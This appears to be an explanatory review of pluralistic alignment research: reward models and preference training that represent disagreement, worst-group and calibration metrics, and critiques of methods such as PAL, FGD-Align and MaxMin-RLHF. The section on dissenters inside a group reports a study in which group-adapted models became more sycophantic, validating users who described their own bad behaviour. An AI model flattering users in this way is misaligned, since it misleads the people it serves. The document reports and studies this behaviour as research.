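The test on real opinions used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 questions (China) and 712 (Japan) per country. The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, with GR-IPO. For each question, the winning response was the country's most popular answer and the losing one was another answer picked at random. Averaged over five seeds, GR-IPO had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary IPO, and the groups' losses were closer together. It gave more weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before this stage of training. The evidence is encouraging but small-scale, since only a tenth of the questions were used for testing and China's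 accuracy therefore depended on about 31 of them. Ramesh and colleagues also say that the method has no significant advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

### From groups to single people

If it is unfair for a model to fail a group, it seems unfair for it to fail a person too. The formula for a_g also works for one person's votes. When scoring individuals, researchers distinguish between seen users, whose earlier votes were in the training data, and unseen users, who are new to the model. Unseen users are the more important test for a deployed product, because most of its users will never have annotated anything.

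Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, built a reward model that assumes people's tastes are blends of a few prototypes. For a prompt c and response x, user i's score is

$$r_i(x, c) = f(x) \cdot \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)}\, g_k(c)$$

Here f(x) is a list of numbers describing the response, g_k(c) describes prototype k's preferences for that prompt, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The model learns f and the prototypes from all users' votes. For a new user, it keeps those fixed and fits only the K weights, which takes very few votes.

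Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, using ten comparisons to place each unseen user. Their baselines were ordinary DPO and personalized DPO, an earlier method that learns about each known user separately.

| Method | Accuracy, seen users | Accuracy, unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalized DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
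| PAL, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Testing only seen users would have missed a weakness in personalized DPO. It did about as well as the large version of PAL for those users, but for new users it was no better than the method that ignores individuals.

But the tastes in this test were artificial. A majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, so a user's taste was a single yes-or-no fact, and ten comparisons were more than enough to find it. The figures are also averages over users, so they don't show how the worst-served user fared.

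Variational preference learning (VPL) uses an encoder instead of prototypes. The encoder is a network that uses evidence about a user, such as earlier choices, to estimate a hidden description of that user's taste, including how uncertain the estimate is. The reward model takes this description as an extra input, so VPL can respond to a new user without retraining.

Both methods have since been tested on Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues' benchmark of individual users' needs, which is closer to real requests than the earlier tests. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user. The PAL and VPL models in the table below use an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama.

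| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no user profile | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| VPL, no profile | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| VPL, with profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| PAL, no profile | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |
| PAL, with profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told the user's criteria | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The last row shows that the task is easy once the model knows what the user wants. The hard part is working that out from the user's history. Standard reward models became less accurate when the raw history was pasted into the prompt. When another model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria, accuracy returned to its earlier level and often rose above it. Newer general models may well do better than those tested.

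PAL's score fell from 92% on the Reddit summaries to between 49% and 57% here, but this does not clearly show that the method is at fault. There was only one question per user, so there were no earlier votes to fit each user's weights to. Ma and colleagues instead used a network that estimates the weights from a text profile. They also adapted VPL to use profiles, and trained both methods on data from a different source. The drop could come from the adaptation, the change of data, or real needs being harder to summarise than a taste for short summaries.

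Having one question per user also makes each person's accuracy either 0% or 100%. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model repeatedly fails the same people, which was the egalitarian's worry. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that predicting one person's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents disagreement across a population.

It is also unclear how much a high score helps in practice. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and compared the models' ranking on that task with their ranking on the benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.26, rising to 0.37 when the reward models were used to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Two older benchmarks did worse, at 0.14 or below. But these correlations are weak and come from only six models, so they don't justify the researchers' claim that developers can use the benchmark to choose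 reward models with confidence.

### Levelling down

A common objection to egalitarian measures is that they can reward making people worse off. Take the model with 100% accuracy for the majority and 60% for the dissenters. If a developer damages it until the majority's accuracy falls to 70%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, even though nobody has gained.

This is a good reason never to report the gap alone, but it doesn't count against worst-group accuracy, which stays at 60%. Rawls's principle also concerns how well the worst-off group does, not how far it is behind. The gap can also widen while every group gains, and anyone judging by it would then reject training that helped everyone. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer survey questions as particular demographic groups would. Every group's score improved, but the gap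 between the best- and worst-served groups widened on all five demographic dimensions.

Worst-group accuracy does have a related weakness. It counts a change from 100% and 60% to 61% and 61% as an improvement, although the majority loses 39 points so that the minority can gain one. Hashimoto and colleagues accept that their approach inherits this objection, which economists raised against Rawls in the 1970s as extreme aversion to risk, and they don't try to answer it. Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to minimise a blend of the average and worst-group losses:

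$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) + \chi \max_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

Here μ_g is group g's weight in the average, and χ runs from 0, where only the average matters, to 1, where only the worst-served group does. With two equally weighted groups and χ at one half, the worse-served group gets three-quarters of the weight. Ramesh and colleagues leave open how to choose χ. That seems right to me, since the choice is a moral one that no experiment will settle, but it means two developers can both call their models fair and mean quite different things.

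### Dissenters inside a group

The other objection is that a group's score is itself an average. If all five people in the example belong to one demographic group, its average hides the two dissenters.

The experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows this in practice. They started from American survey data and defined 13 groups by political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. For each group and question, they wrote pairs of replies in which the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected one argued for a different answer. They then adapted four language models to each group in three ways: by naming the group in the prompt, by fine-tuning on the preferred replies, and by DPO on the pairs. They scored each model by mode match, the share of up to 265 new questions on which it favoured the group's most common answer.

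DPO worked best, and it taught the models something specific to their own group. On questions where groups' most common answers differed, the models chose their own group's answer 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1%, and another group's answer 28.0% of the time, down slightly from 29.1%. Some groups benefited more than others. Models adapted to Democrats started ahead of those adapted to Republicans and gained more, roughly doubling the gap. Models adapted to women started behind those adapted to men, gained about three times as much, and overtook them. The wider gaps on education and income could be due to the choice of test questions. Zhao and colleagues also trained each adapted model only once.

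Mode match ignores everyone in a group who disagrees with its most common answer. If 40% of a group choose one answer, 35% another and 25% a third, a model that always gives the first scores 100% while contradicting 60% of the group. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a model offered as speaking for a group "carries its plurality and not its range". Some people are left out altogether, such as political independents who lean towards neither party. Ramesh and colleagues' test on five countries has the same limitation, because only each country's most popular answer counts.

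Zhao and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that an assistant takes one stance per conversation, and that steering a model towards a group doesn't require it to reproduce the group's internal disagreements. This is reasonable if the user asked for the group's typical view, but less so if a developer assigns the model to users based on their demographics, since many of those users won't hold that view.

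Their study also found side effects that measures of agreement with the group would miss. They tested the adapted models for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, using prompts that didn't reveal the user's demographics. Some of the changes depended on the group. Models adapted to Democrats became more validating towards people who described their own bad behaviour, though only in three of the four base models, while models adapted to Republicans became less validating. Other measures moved in the opposite direction within the same model, so averaging all the measures hid at least half of the change. The researchers caution that some of this may reflect a change in moral outlook learned from the training data rather than more sycophancy.

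Egalitarians can answer the objection about dissenters by scoring every vote instead of each group's most common answer. In the three-way example, the model's accuracy for the group would be 40%, not 100%. The lower score shows that many members are dissatisfied, but not whether they are the same people each time. Splitting the group further, say by age and religion as well as gender, might identify members who are repeatedly dissatisfied, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that each extra split leaves fewer respondents for each estimate. The method of Hashimoto and colleagues needs no group labels, so it can protect dissenters whom demographic categories miss, provided there are enough of them and their votes are not mostly noise.

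## The case for scoring how well a model reflects disagreement

A third view is that a model's score should depend on how closely its split between two responses matches people's, without dividing those people into groups. If people split 60–40, a good model should express 60–40. This requires several votes on each comparison but no record of who cast them.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) argue for scoring how well a model reflects disagreement. Their reasons are that people's preferences shift with context, demographic traits explain only part of the variation, and narrow groups supply too little data for training. They call accuracy "ill-suited" to their purpose because they aren't trying to predict the decision of the majority or of any particular group.

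Their case assumes that the disagreement is worth reproducing. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreement in two datasets that later work relies on. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers classified samples of these disagreements by hand. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while length contributed to 38% and 44%. Formatting and unclear prompts were also common causes. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't look like carelessness, but much of it isn't about values either, so a model that reproduces it may mainly reflect how long people like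 answers to be.

Ordinary reward models score two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagree about them as when they agree, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained one of their models on merged ratings to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner, and by 1.34 points where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

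### Distance from the split

Let P(y) be the share of people who choose answer y, and Q(y) the share or probability the model gives it. Total variation is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

With two answers, this is simply the gap between the two percentages. Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

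$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of this divergence. With base-2 logarithms, both run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which one they report, and with which base, because the numbers differ a lot.

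Log loss against the vote shares is

$$-\sum_y P(y)\ln Q(y)$$

It is lowest when Q equals P, but even then it is above zero if people disagree. The squared error, also called the Brier score, is (P − Q)² for one of the two answers. Here is how three models score on a single 3–2 comparison from the five-person example.

| Score | Model gives majority answer 50% | 60% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-label accuracy | tie | correct | correct |
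| Total variation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.085 | 0 | 0.454 |
| Log loss | 0.693 | 0.673 | 1.848 |
| Squared error | 0.010 | 0 | 0.152 |

Every score except accuracy is best at 60%. These scores differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. Log loss becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to an answer that somebody chose, whereas total variation may increase only slightly. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with three answers that people choose 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% leaves out the view of one person in ten, but its total variation is only 0.1.

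The result also depends on how researchers obtain Q. They can read the model's probabilities for each option, sample many answers and count them, or ask the model to estimate the percentages, and these methods can give different distributions. A model can also closely match the whole population while reversing the views of groups within it.

### Pairwise calibration

Even when a reward model matches the split, reinforcement learning can push the chatbot towards the majority answer. Halpern and colleagues call this effect preference collapse in their 2026 survey. The 2025 paper's remedy is to train several reward models, each with a consistent outlook, and then use each one to train a separate language model. A developer can show users all the models' answers, let each user choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request.

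The set of reward models, or ensemble, should divide as people do. Give reward model j a weight αⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. The ensemble's split on a comparison is the total weight of the models that prefer y₁:

$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)]$$

If p* is the share of people who prefer y₁, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when the average of (p̂ − p*)² over comparisons is at most ε.

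In the five-person example, a single reward model that always matches the majority has an error of 0.16 on each of the 40 split comparisons, or 0.064 overall. The error falls to zero if a second model is added that matches the first on the 60 unanimous comparisons and the dissenters on the rest, with the two weighted 60–40. The second model then represents the two dissenters exactly. But if the dissent rotates among all five people, the vote shares don't change, so the same ensemble is still perfectly calibrated even though its second model represents nobody. Because infinitely many mixtures of opinion can produce the same vote shares, Halpern and colleagues look for any ensemble that fits and do not claim to recover the real groups.

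A fairly small ensemble is enough in principle. If we pick k people at random and give each a reward model that matches their preferences perfectly, the ensemble's split is a poll of k people. Its expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), so some ensemble of 25 models has a squared error of at most 0.01, or an error of roughly 10 percentage points. But finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even with one prompt and known vote shares. In practice, the researchers train reward models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and then readjust the weights.

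They tested ensembles of up to eight models on four datasets. The benchmark was the best possible score for a single model that always names one winner. Ensembles of two to four models beat it on every dataset, and the gains tapered off at around six. The benchmark is easy to beat when majorities are narrow, which weakens this result. If m is the majority's share on a comparison, the benchmark's error is (1 − m)², and that of a constant 50% prediction is (m − 0.5)². The first exceeds the second by 0.75 − m, so a constant 50% beats the benchmark whenever the majority's share averages below 75%. It averages 63% on MultiPref and 74% on HelpSteer2, so an ensemble of two reward models that always disagreed would have beaten the benchmark on both. The result is stronger evidence on a dataset of Reddit summaries, where the average is 84%. A tougher comparison would have been a single reward model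 trained on vote shares, which can also predict values such as 60%.

The measured error also includes noise from having so few votes. With five votes on a 60–40 comparison, this noise adds 0.048 on average to every ensemble's squared error, even a perfect one's. It doesn't favour any ensemble, but it means the raw score isn't a direct measure of distance from the true split.

Halpern and colleagues name two further limits. First, a match on pairs does not guarantee a match on larger choices, such as the share of people who would rank a response first out of ten. Second, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often better than reflecting public opinion on the most sensitive questions.

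### Rewards with a spread

Another way to represent disagreement is to give each response a range of rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, start from what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the model's input. Who is choosing is one example, and a passing mood or a different reading of the instructions is another. In one version of their method, each response a has a mean reward μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and the probability that a beats b is

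$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises −ln P for each recorded choice. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, a wins 76% of the time. If both are 3, it wins 59% of the time. Another version, the categorical model, drops the bell curve and learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values.

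To summarise how much hidden context affects a dataset, the researchers use the share of the variation in reward that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The researchers tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two without labelling which was which. The lower r² therefore indicated a conflict that nobody had labelled.

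The spread can also help a reward model avoid favouring harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25.1% of the time. This fell to 13.4% when the categorical model scored each response by the bottom 1% of its reward distribution, which penalises responses that people might strongly object to. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was also lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the standard model. However, the experiment involved two sets of instructions, not two communities with different values, and a large spread can equally come from one person's inconsistency.

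The spread is also hard to interpret because pairwise choices alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. Multiplying them all by ten leaves every predicted probability the same, and so does adding a constant to every mean. A variance of 4 therefore has no meaning by itself. The r² measure avoids this problem because neither change affects it. However, the mean and standard deviation remained strongly correlated in a model that Fang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 vote shares, which suggests that the model had not learned to separate quality from disagreement.

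Their solution is to add labels showing whether each individual response clears a low and a high quality threshold. For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1 and a response clears them with probabilities of 84% and 50%, the only normal distribution that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The labels in their experiments came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so the scale reflects machine judgements of quality, not the opinions of a population of people.

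The results are mixed. After training on MultiPref, one version with thresholds scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% without thresholds and 71.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares. But most RewardBench items have a right answer. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary model did slightly better than the version with thresholds, with 59.3% against 58.2% and a Brier score of 0.236 against 0.239. After training on two other datasets, the version with thresholds did somewhat better than the ordinary model on those votes.

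### How FGD-Align makes soft targets

FGD-Align, the method of Pan and colleagues, uses a single model but trains it towards graded targets. The name comes from fuzzy group decision-making, a branch of decision theory that represents vague judgements as ranges. The method has four steps.

1. Turn each graded vote into a low, middle and high value. "A is clearly better" becomes (0.8, 0.9, 1.0), "A is slightly better" becomes (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), and a tie becomes (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). Votes for B mirror these.
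2. Merge the annotators' votes on each criterion, such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The method finds a consensus that discounts outlying votes, ranks annotators by how close they are to it, and gives most weight to the middle of the ranking.
3. Merge the criteria, giving more weight to those on which annotators agree more.
4. Average the low, middle and high values into one number μ between 0 and 1, and use it as the training target.

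If P is the probability the model gives to A being better, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\mu \ln P - (1-\mu)\ln(1-P)$$

This is log loss with μ in place of the vote share. On its own, each comparison pulls P towards μ, whereas ordinary DPO keeps pushing it towards 1.

The formulas for the merging step suggest that it favours the majority, although Pan and colleagues present it as a balance between consensus and minority opinion. Suppose three of five people say A is clearly better and two say B is clearly better. With the published settings, the three closest to the consensus get about 73% of the weight, and the two dissenters get 27% instead of 40%. The resulting target is about 0.68, which is softer than a majority label but closer to the majority's view than the 0.58 that a plain average of the grades would give. With four annotators, as in MultiPref, a lone dissenter gets 7% of the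 weight instead of 25%.

### What the FGD-Align results support

For each of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the researchers drew 200 comparisons on which annotators largely agreed and 200 contested ones, on which they largely disagreed. A third dataset reuses MultiPref with four language models as annotators, and has 200 agreed and 115 contested comparisons. The researchers report consensus accuracy on the agreed comparisons and the Probability Deviation Score (PDS), which rewards predictions near 50%, on the contested ones. A third score, AUROC (also called ROC AUC), is the chance that the model's prediction is closer to 50% on a random contested comparison than on a random agreed one.

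These are the MultiPref results for the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for versions of it trained with each method. KTO, IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO.

| Method | Consensus accuracy | PDS | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.7250 | 0.9199 | 0.7257 |
| DPO | 0.7950 | 0.8998 | 0.7506 |
| KTO | 0.8150 | 0.8824 | 0.7360 |
| IPO | 0.8400 | 0.7478 | 0.7742 |
| SimPO | 0.8950 | 0.5974 | 0.7464 |
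| FGD-Align | 0.9000 | 0.9214 | 0.8119 |

FGD-Align has the best figure in every column, here and on the other two datasets, but some of its leads are small. Its accuracy here is 0.9000 and SimPO's is 0.8950, a difference of one correct answer (180 against 179). Its lead over SimPO is two answers on HelpSteer2 and eight on the dataset where language models supplied the votes. With 200 test items, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so leads of one or two answers are too small to show that FGD-Align is more accurate than SimPO. The choice of test items is unlikely to explain its 21-answer lead over ordinary DPO on MultiPref.

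The PDS of 0.9214 is likewise almost the same as the starting model's 0.9199. On contested comparisons, the trained model's predicted probabilities are on average 7.9 points away from 50%, compared with 8.0 points for the starting model. FGD-Align kept the caution the model already had, which is still worth something because SimPO reached the same accuracy by making its predictions far more certain everywhere.

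The clearest support for the method is that AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.81, which means the trained model is better at telling contested comparisons from agreed ones. A cruder method, which softens every training label by the same amount, gave an AUROC of about 0.55 and an accuracy of 71% to 74%. This suggests that it helps to soften labels according to how much people disagreed.

The claim of greater stability has much less support. Pan and colleagues tracked three methods over five passes through the MultiPref training data. FGD-Align's PDS went from 0.9185 to 0.9214, while SimPO's fell from 0.9037 to 0.5877. These results show that longer training did not make FGD-Align overconfident, but not that a second training run would give the same result. The paper's main text mentions no random seeds, repeated runs or error bars.

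One of the paper's comparisons suggests that chance may matter a good deal. When the researchers replaced the three-value ranges with their middle values alone, accuracy fell from 0.9000 to 0.8550, a difference of nine answers. They credit the ranges with capturing uncertainty. But every range is symmetrical and has the same width, so the published formulas give the annotators the same weights either way. Averaging the ranges also gives the same μ as averaging the middle values. If nothing else differed between the two versions, they had identical training targets, and the nine-answer difference, which is nine times the lead over SimPO, must come from something else, such as the random seed.

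### The Probability Deviation Score

For N contested comparisons, the definition is

$$\text{PDS} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |P_i - 0.5|$$

The lowest possible score is 0.5, because a probability can't be more than 0.5 away from 0.5, although Pan and colleagues say the score runs from 0 to 1. SimPO's 0.5974 is therefore close to the minimum. Its predictions are on average about 40 percentage points from an even split, such as 90–10.

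A model that gives every pair 50%, whatever the prompt, gets a perfect PDS. The other two scores would reveal this, since its AUROC would be 0.5 and its accuracy no better than guessing. A subtler problem arises when people lean one way. On a 3–2 split, a model that gives the majority answer 60%, matching the split, scores 0.9, while one that gives it 50% scores 1. A model that gives it 40%, which reverses the split, also scores 0.9. FGD-Align's loss therefore trains the model toward μ, while its evaluation gives the highest score for 50% on the same comparison.

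PDS also does not show whether a model favours the majority or the minority view. Reversing any trained model's lean on every contested comparison, so that 70–30 becomes 30–70, leaves its PDS unchanged. Its AUROC also stays the same because it depends only on the distance from 50%, as does its consensus accuracy because it covers only the agreed comparisons. The paper says that FGD-Align "better preserves minority preferences", but these three scores, even combined, cannot distinguish a model that leans towards the minority from one that leans equally far towards the majority.

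PDS is more defensible as a check on overconfidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reward model facing a divided audience should either call a tie or show a smaller preference than usual. SimPO does neither, as its score shows. Researchers can compute PDS knowing only that people disagreed, and four or five votes on a comparison leave the true split uncertain anyway. But where vote shares are available, as they are for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, log loss or squared error would also catch the overconfidence, without rewarding a model for ignoring a real lean toward one response.

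### Variety in the output

Pan and colleagues also used Self-BLEU and entropy to measure how varied the models' answers were on prompts where annotators had disagreed. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's answers to the same prompt overlap in wording, so a lower score means more variety. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers.

| Model | Self-BLEU | Entropy |
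|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.696 | 6.66 |
| DPO | 0.736 | 5.75 |
| SimPO | 0.988 | 1.33 |
| FGD-Align | 0.572 | 6.87 |

SimPO's figures are a warning sign, because a model that gives nearly the same text every time can't be reflecting a divided public by varying its answers. But varied text doesn't show that a model reflects disagreement. Ten differently worded arguments for car-free streets would count as varied even if 40% of residents opposed the policy. And a model with two stock replies, one for and one against, would look repetitive even if it gave them in the right proportions.

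Wu and Bodhwani add that high entropy may reflect uncertainty that doesn't correspond to any disagreement among people, and that a narrow range of answers is correct where people mostly agree. Even when the only answers are "for" and "against", entropy has the same bias as PDS, because it peaks at a 50–50 split however public opinion is divided. FGD-Align's answers were more varied than the starting model's, but without a record of what people believe about each prompt, there is no way to tell whether the extra variety brought the model closer to their views.

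## Does a good majority score hide minority failure?

It can, because overall accuracy is a weighted average. Let w_g be the share of all votes that group g casts, and a_g the model's accuracy on those votes. Then

$$\text{pooled-vote accuracy} = \sum_g w_g\, a_g$$

In the five-person example, the total is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 60% = 84%. It is also 84% when the dissent rotates and all five people are at 84%.

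The same identity limits how much a score can hide. If pooled-vote accuracy is A, a group with a share w of the votes does worst when the model is right about everyone else, so

$$a_{\text{group}} \ge 1 - \frac{1-A}{w}$$

If overall accuracy is 84%, the model must be at least 60% accurate for a group with 40% of the votes, so its accuracy for the two dissenters is as low as the overall score allows. Accuracy could be as low as 20% for a group with 20% of the votes, and the model could be wrong every time about a group with 16% or less. Majority-label accuracy sets no such minimum because it doesn't count the outvoted people's choices.

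### Errors that cancel

Scores for matching a distribution can hide even more, because errors in a predicted split can cancel completely, whereas low accuracy for one group always lowers the pooled accuracy a little. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model reverses the preferences of two equal groups, and errors of 60 points in opposite directions leave a total error of zero.

Wu and Bodhwani present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of survey respondents, suggests that a milder version could arise if a model picks up national percentages from published polls in its training data without learning how the groups behind them differ.

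Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, found a gap of this kind between aggregate and individual results. The original PRISM dataset contains ratings of chatbot responses by 1,500 people from 75 countries. For *PRISM-X*, 530 of these people talked to four models and ranked them. The researchers also gave GPT-4o each person's profile and conversations and asked it to predict the ranking. Estimates of the models' overall strengths based on GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with estimates based on people's rankings. But GPT-4o picked a person's favourite model only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own numerical ratings matched their top-ranked model 69% of the time, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. A high correlation is easier to reach with only four models, but it is clearly a poor measure of how well GPT-4o predicts individual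 preferences.

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty and colleagues tried in 2024 to show, by proof and by experiment, that training on pooled preferences fails minorities. Their theorem compares the model that ordinary RLHF produces with the model that would be best for group u alone. The shortfall, measured by u's own reward, is the alignment gap, which is a kind of regret. They state that

$$\text{alignment gap for } u \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L D^2}\;\epsilon\,\bigl(1-\eta(u)\bigr)$$

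Here η(u) is group u's share of the population, and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their preferences. With more than two, it is u's distance from some group j, minus the largest distance between j and any group other than u. β is the weight of the usual penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and D is an upper bound on the size of the features the reward depends on. λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the training problem.

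The factor 1 − η(u) comes from averaging. On a split comparison in the five-person example, the pooled preference for the majority answer is 60%. That is 40 points from the majority's 100% and 60 points from the dissenters' 0%, so the dissenters are further from the average.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features, and one group that is uniquely far from the rest. In the theorem, "minority" means this most distant group, whatever its size. As printed, the bound nearly doubles when a group shrinks from half the population to one-eleventh. The proof sketch starts from a squared difference between rewards, so the group-size factor should perhaps be squared too, which would make the bound more than triple.

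The theorem is weaker than the label "impossibility result" suggests. If two groups want different things, any single model, including one trained by Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, must serve at least one group less well than the best model for that group would. The theorem doesn't show that pooled training distributes this shortfall worse than other methods would.

The experiments address that more directly, although all their annotators were simulated. In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, even though a review can easily be both positive and short. In the larger test, GPT-4 played users from two groups, based on a description of each group's preferences. The researchers trained one reward model on the pooled choices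 and varied the ratio of the groups. The last column below is recalculated from their figures.

| Majority : minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Paper's "total" | Total weighted by training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

The paper's total is a macro average, which counts both groups equally, so it falls by 12 points as the minority shrinks. A developer whose test data had the same mix as the training data would see the score in the last column. That score is slightly higher at 10:1 than at 1:1, although minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.420, which is worse than guessing.

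Most of the accuracy loss had already happened at 2:1, when the minority still supplied a third of the data. Every accuracy in the table is a multiple of 0.004, which suggests 250 test comparisons per group and a standard error of about three points, so the choice of test items can't explain a fall of 28 points.

The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a reward model for each cluster of users and then trains one language model for whichever cluster is worst off:

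1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts that user's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own users' choices, and repeat from step 1 until the assignments settle.
3. Calculate the language model's average reward under each reward model, and find the lowest.
4. Update the language model towards that reward, with the usual restraint, and return to step 3.

With two groups, the first two steps sorted every user correctly by the fourth round. A weakness of step 3 is that its result depends on how developers put the groups' rewards on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula determines only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged but could change which group counts as worst off.

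GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts. In each of the three pairs of groups, A is the majority and B is the minority. The figures are win rates in per cent, judged by each group's preferences.

| Training | Pair 1: A | Pair 1: B | Pair 2: A | Pair 2: B | Pair 3: A | Pair 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
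| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |

At 10:1, the minority's win rate is below 50% in all three pairs, so GPT-4 judged the responses worse for the minority after training than before it. MaxMin-RLHF has the best win rate for group B every time. However, the paper describes its reward models as learned from an even mix of users, so the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where its lead for B is only 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The results are therefore better evidence that training can harm a minority than that MaxMin-RLHF prevents it, and they don't show whether the method can find a small minority.

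### Evidence from people's votes

An experimenter can make simulated groups as opposed as they like, so results on real votes matter more. Overall scores on PRISM are too low to rule out failure even for large minorities. *PEBS* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on pooled PRISM choices predicted 64% of 5,402 choices by people whose data it had not seen. By the formula above, the model could have reached that score while getting every choice wrong for any one group that cast 36% of the votes or less. The score doesn't show that any group fares that badly, since noise or hard comparisons could also lower it.

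In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary DPO on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by about 3,200 people from several cultures. They compared education groups by preference margin, the log-probability of the response a person chose minus that of the response the person rejected. On both datasets, margins varied widely between groups, and the groups with the fewest comparisons tended to have the lowest margins. The micro average gives those groups little weight.

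The egalitarian view predicts this pattern, and here it appears in data from real people. But a group with a low average margin may still be predicted as accurately as any other, because the size of a margin doesn't affect whether a prediction is correct. If a model doubles all its margins, for example, the average doubles but every prediction stays the same. Imai and colleagues also show the subgroup results only in charts, and chance affects small groups' averages most.

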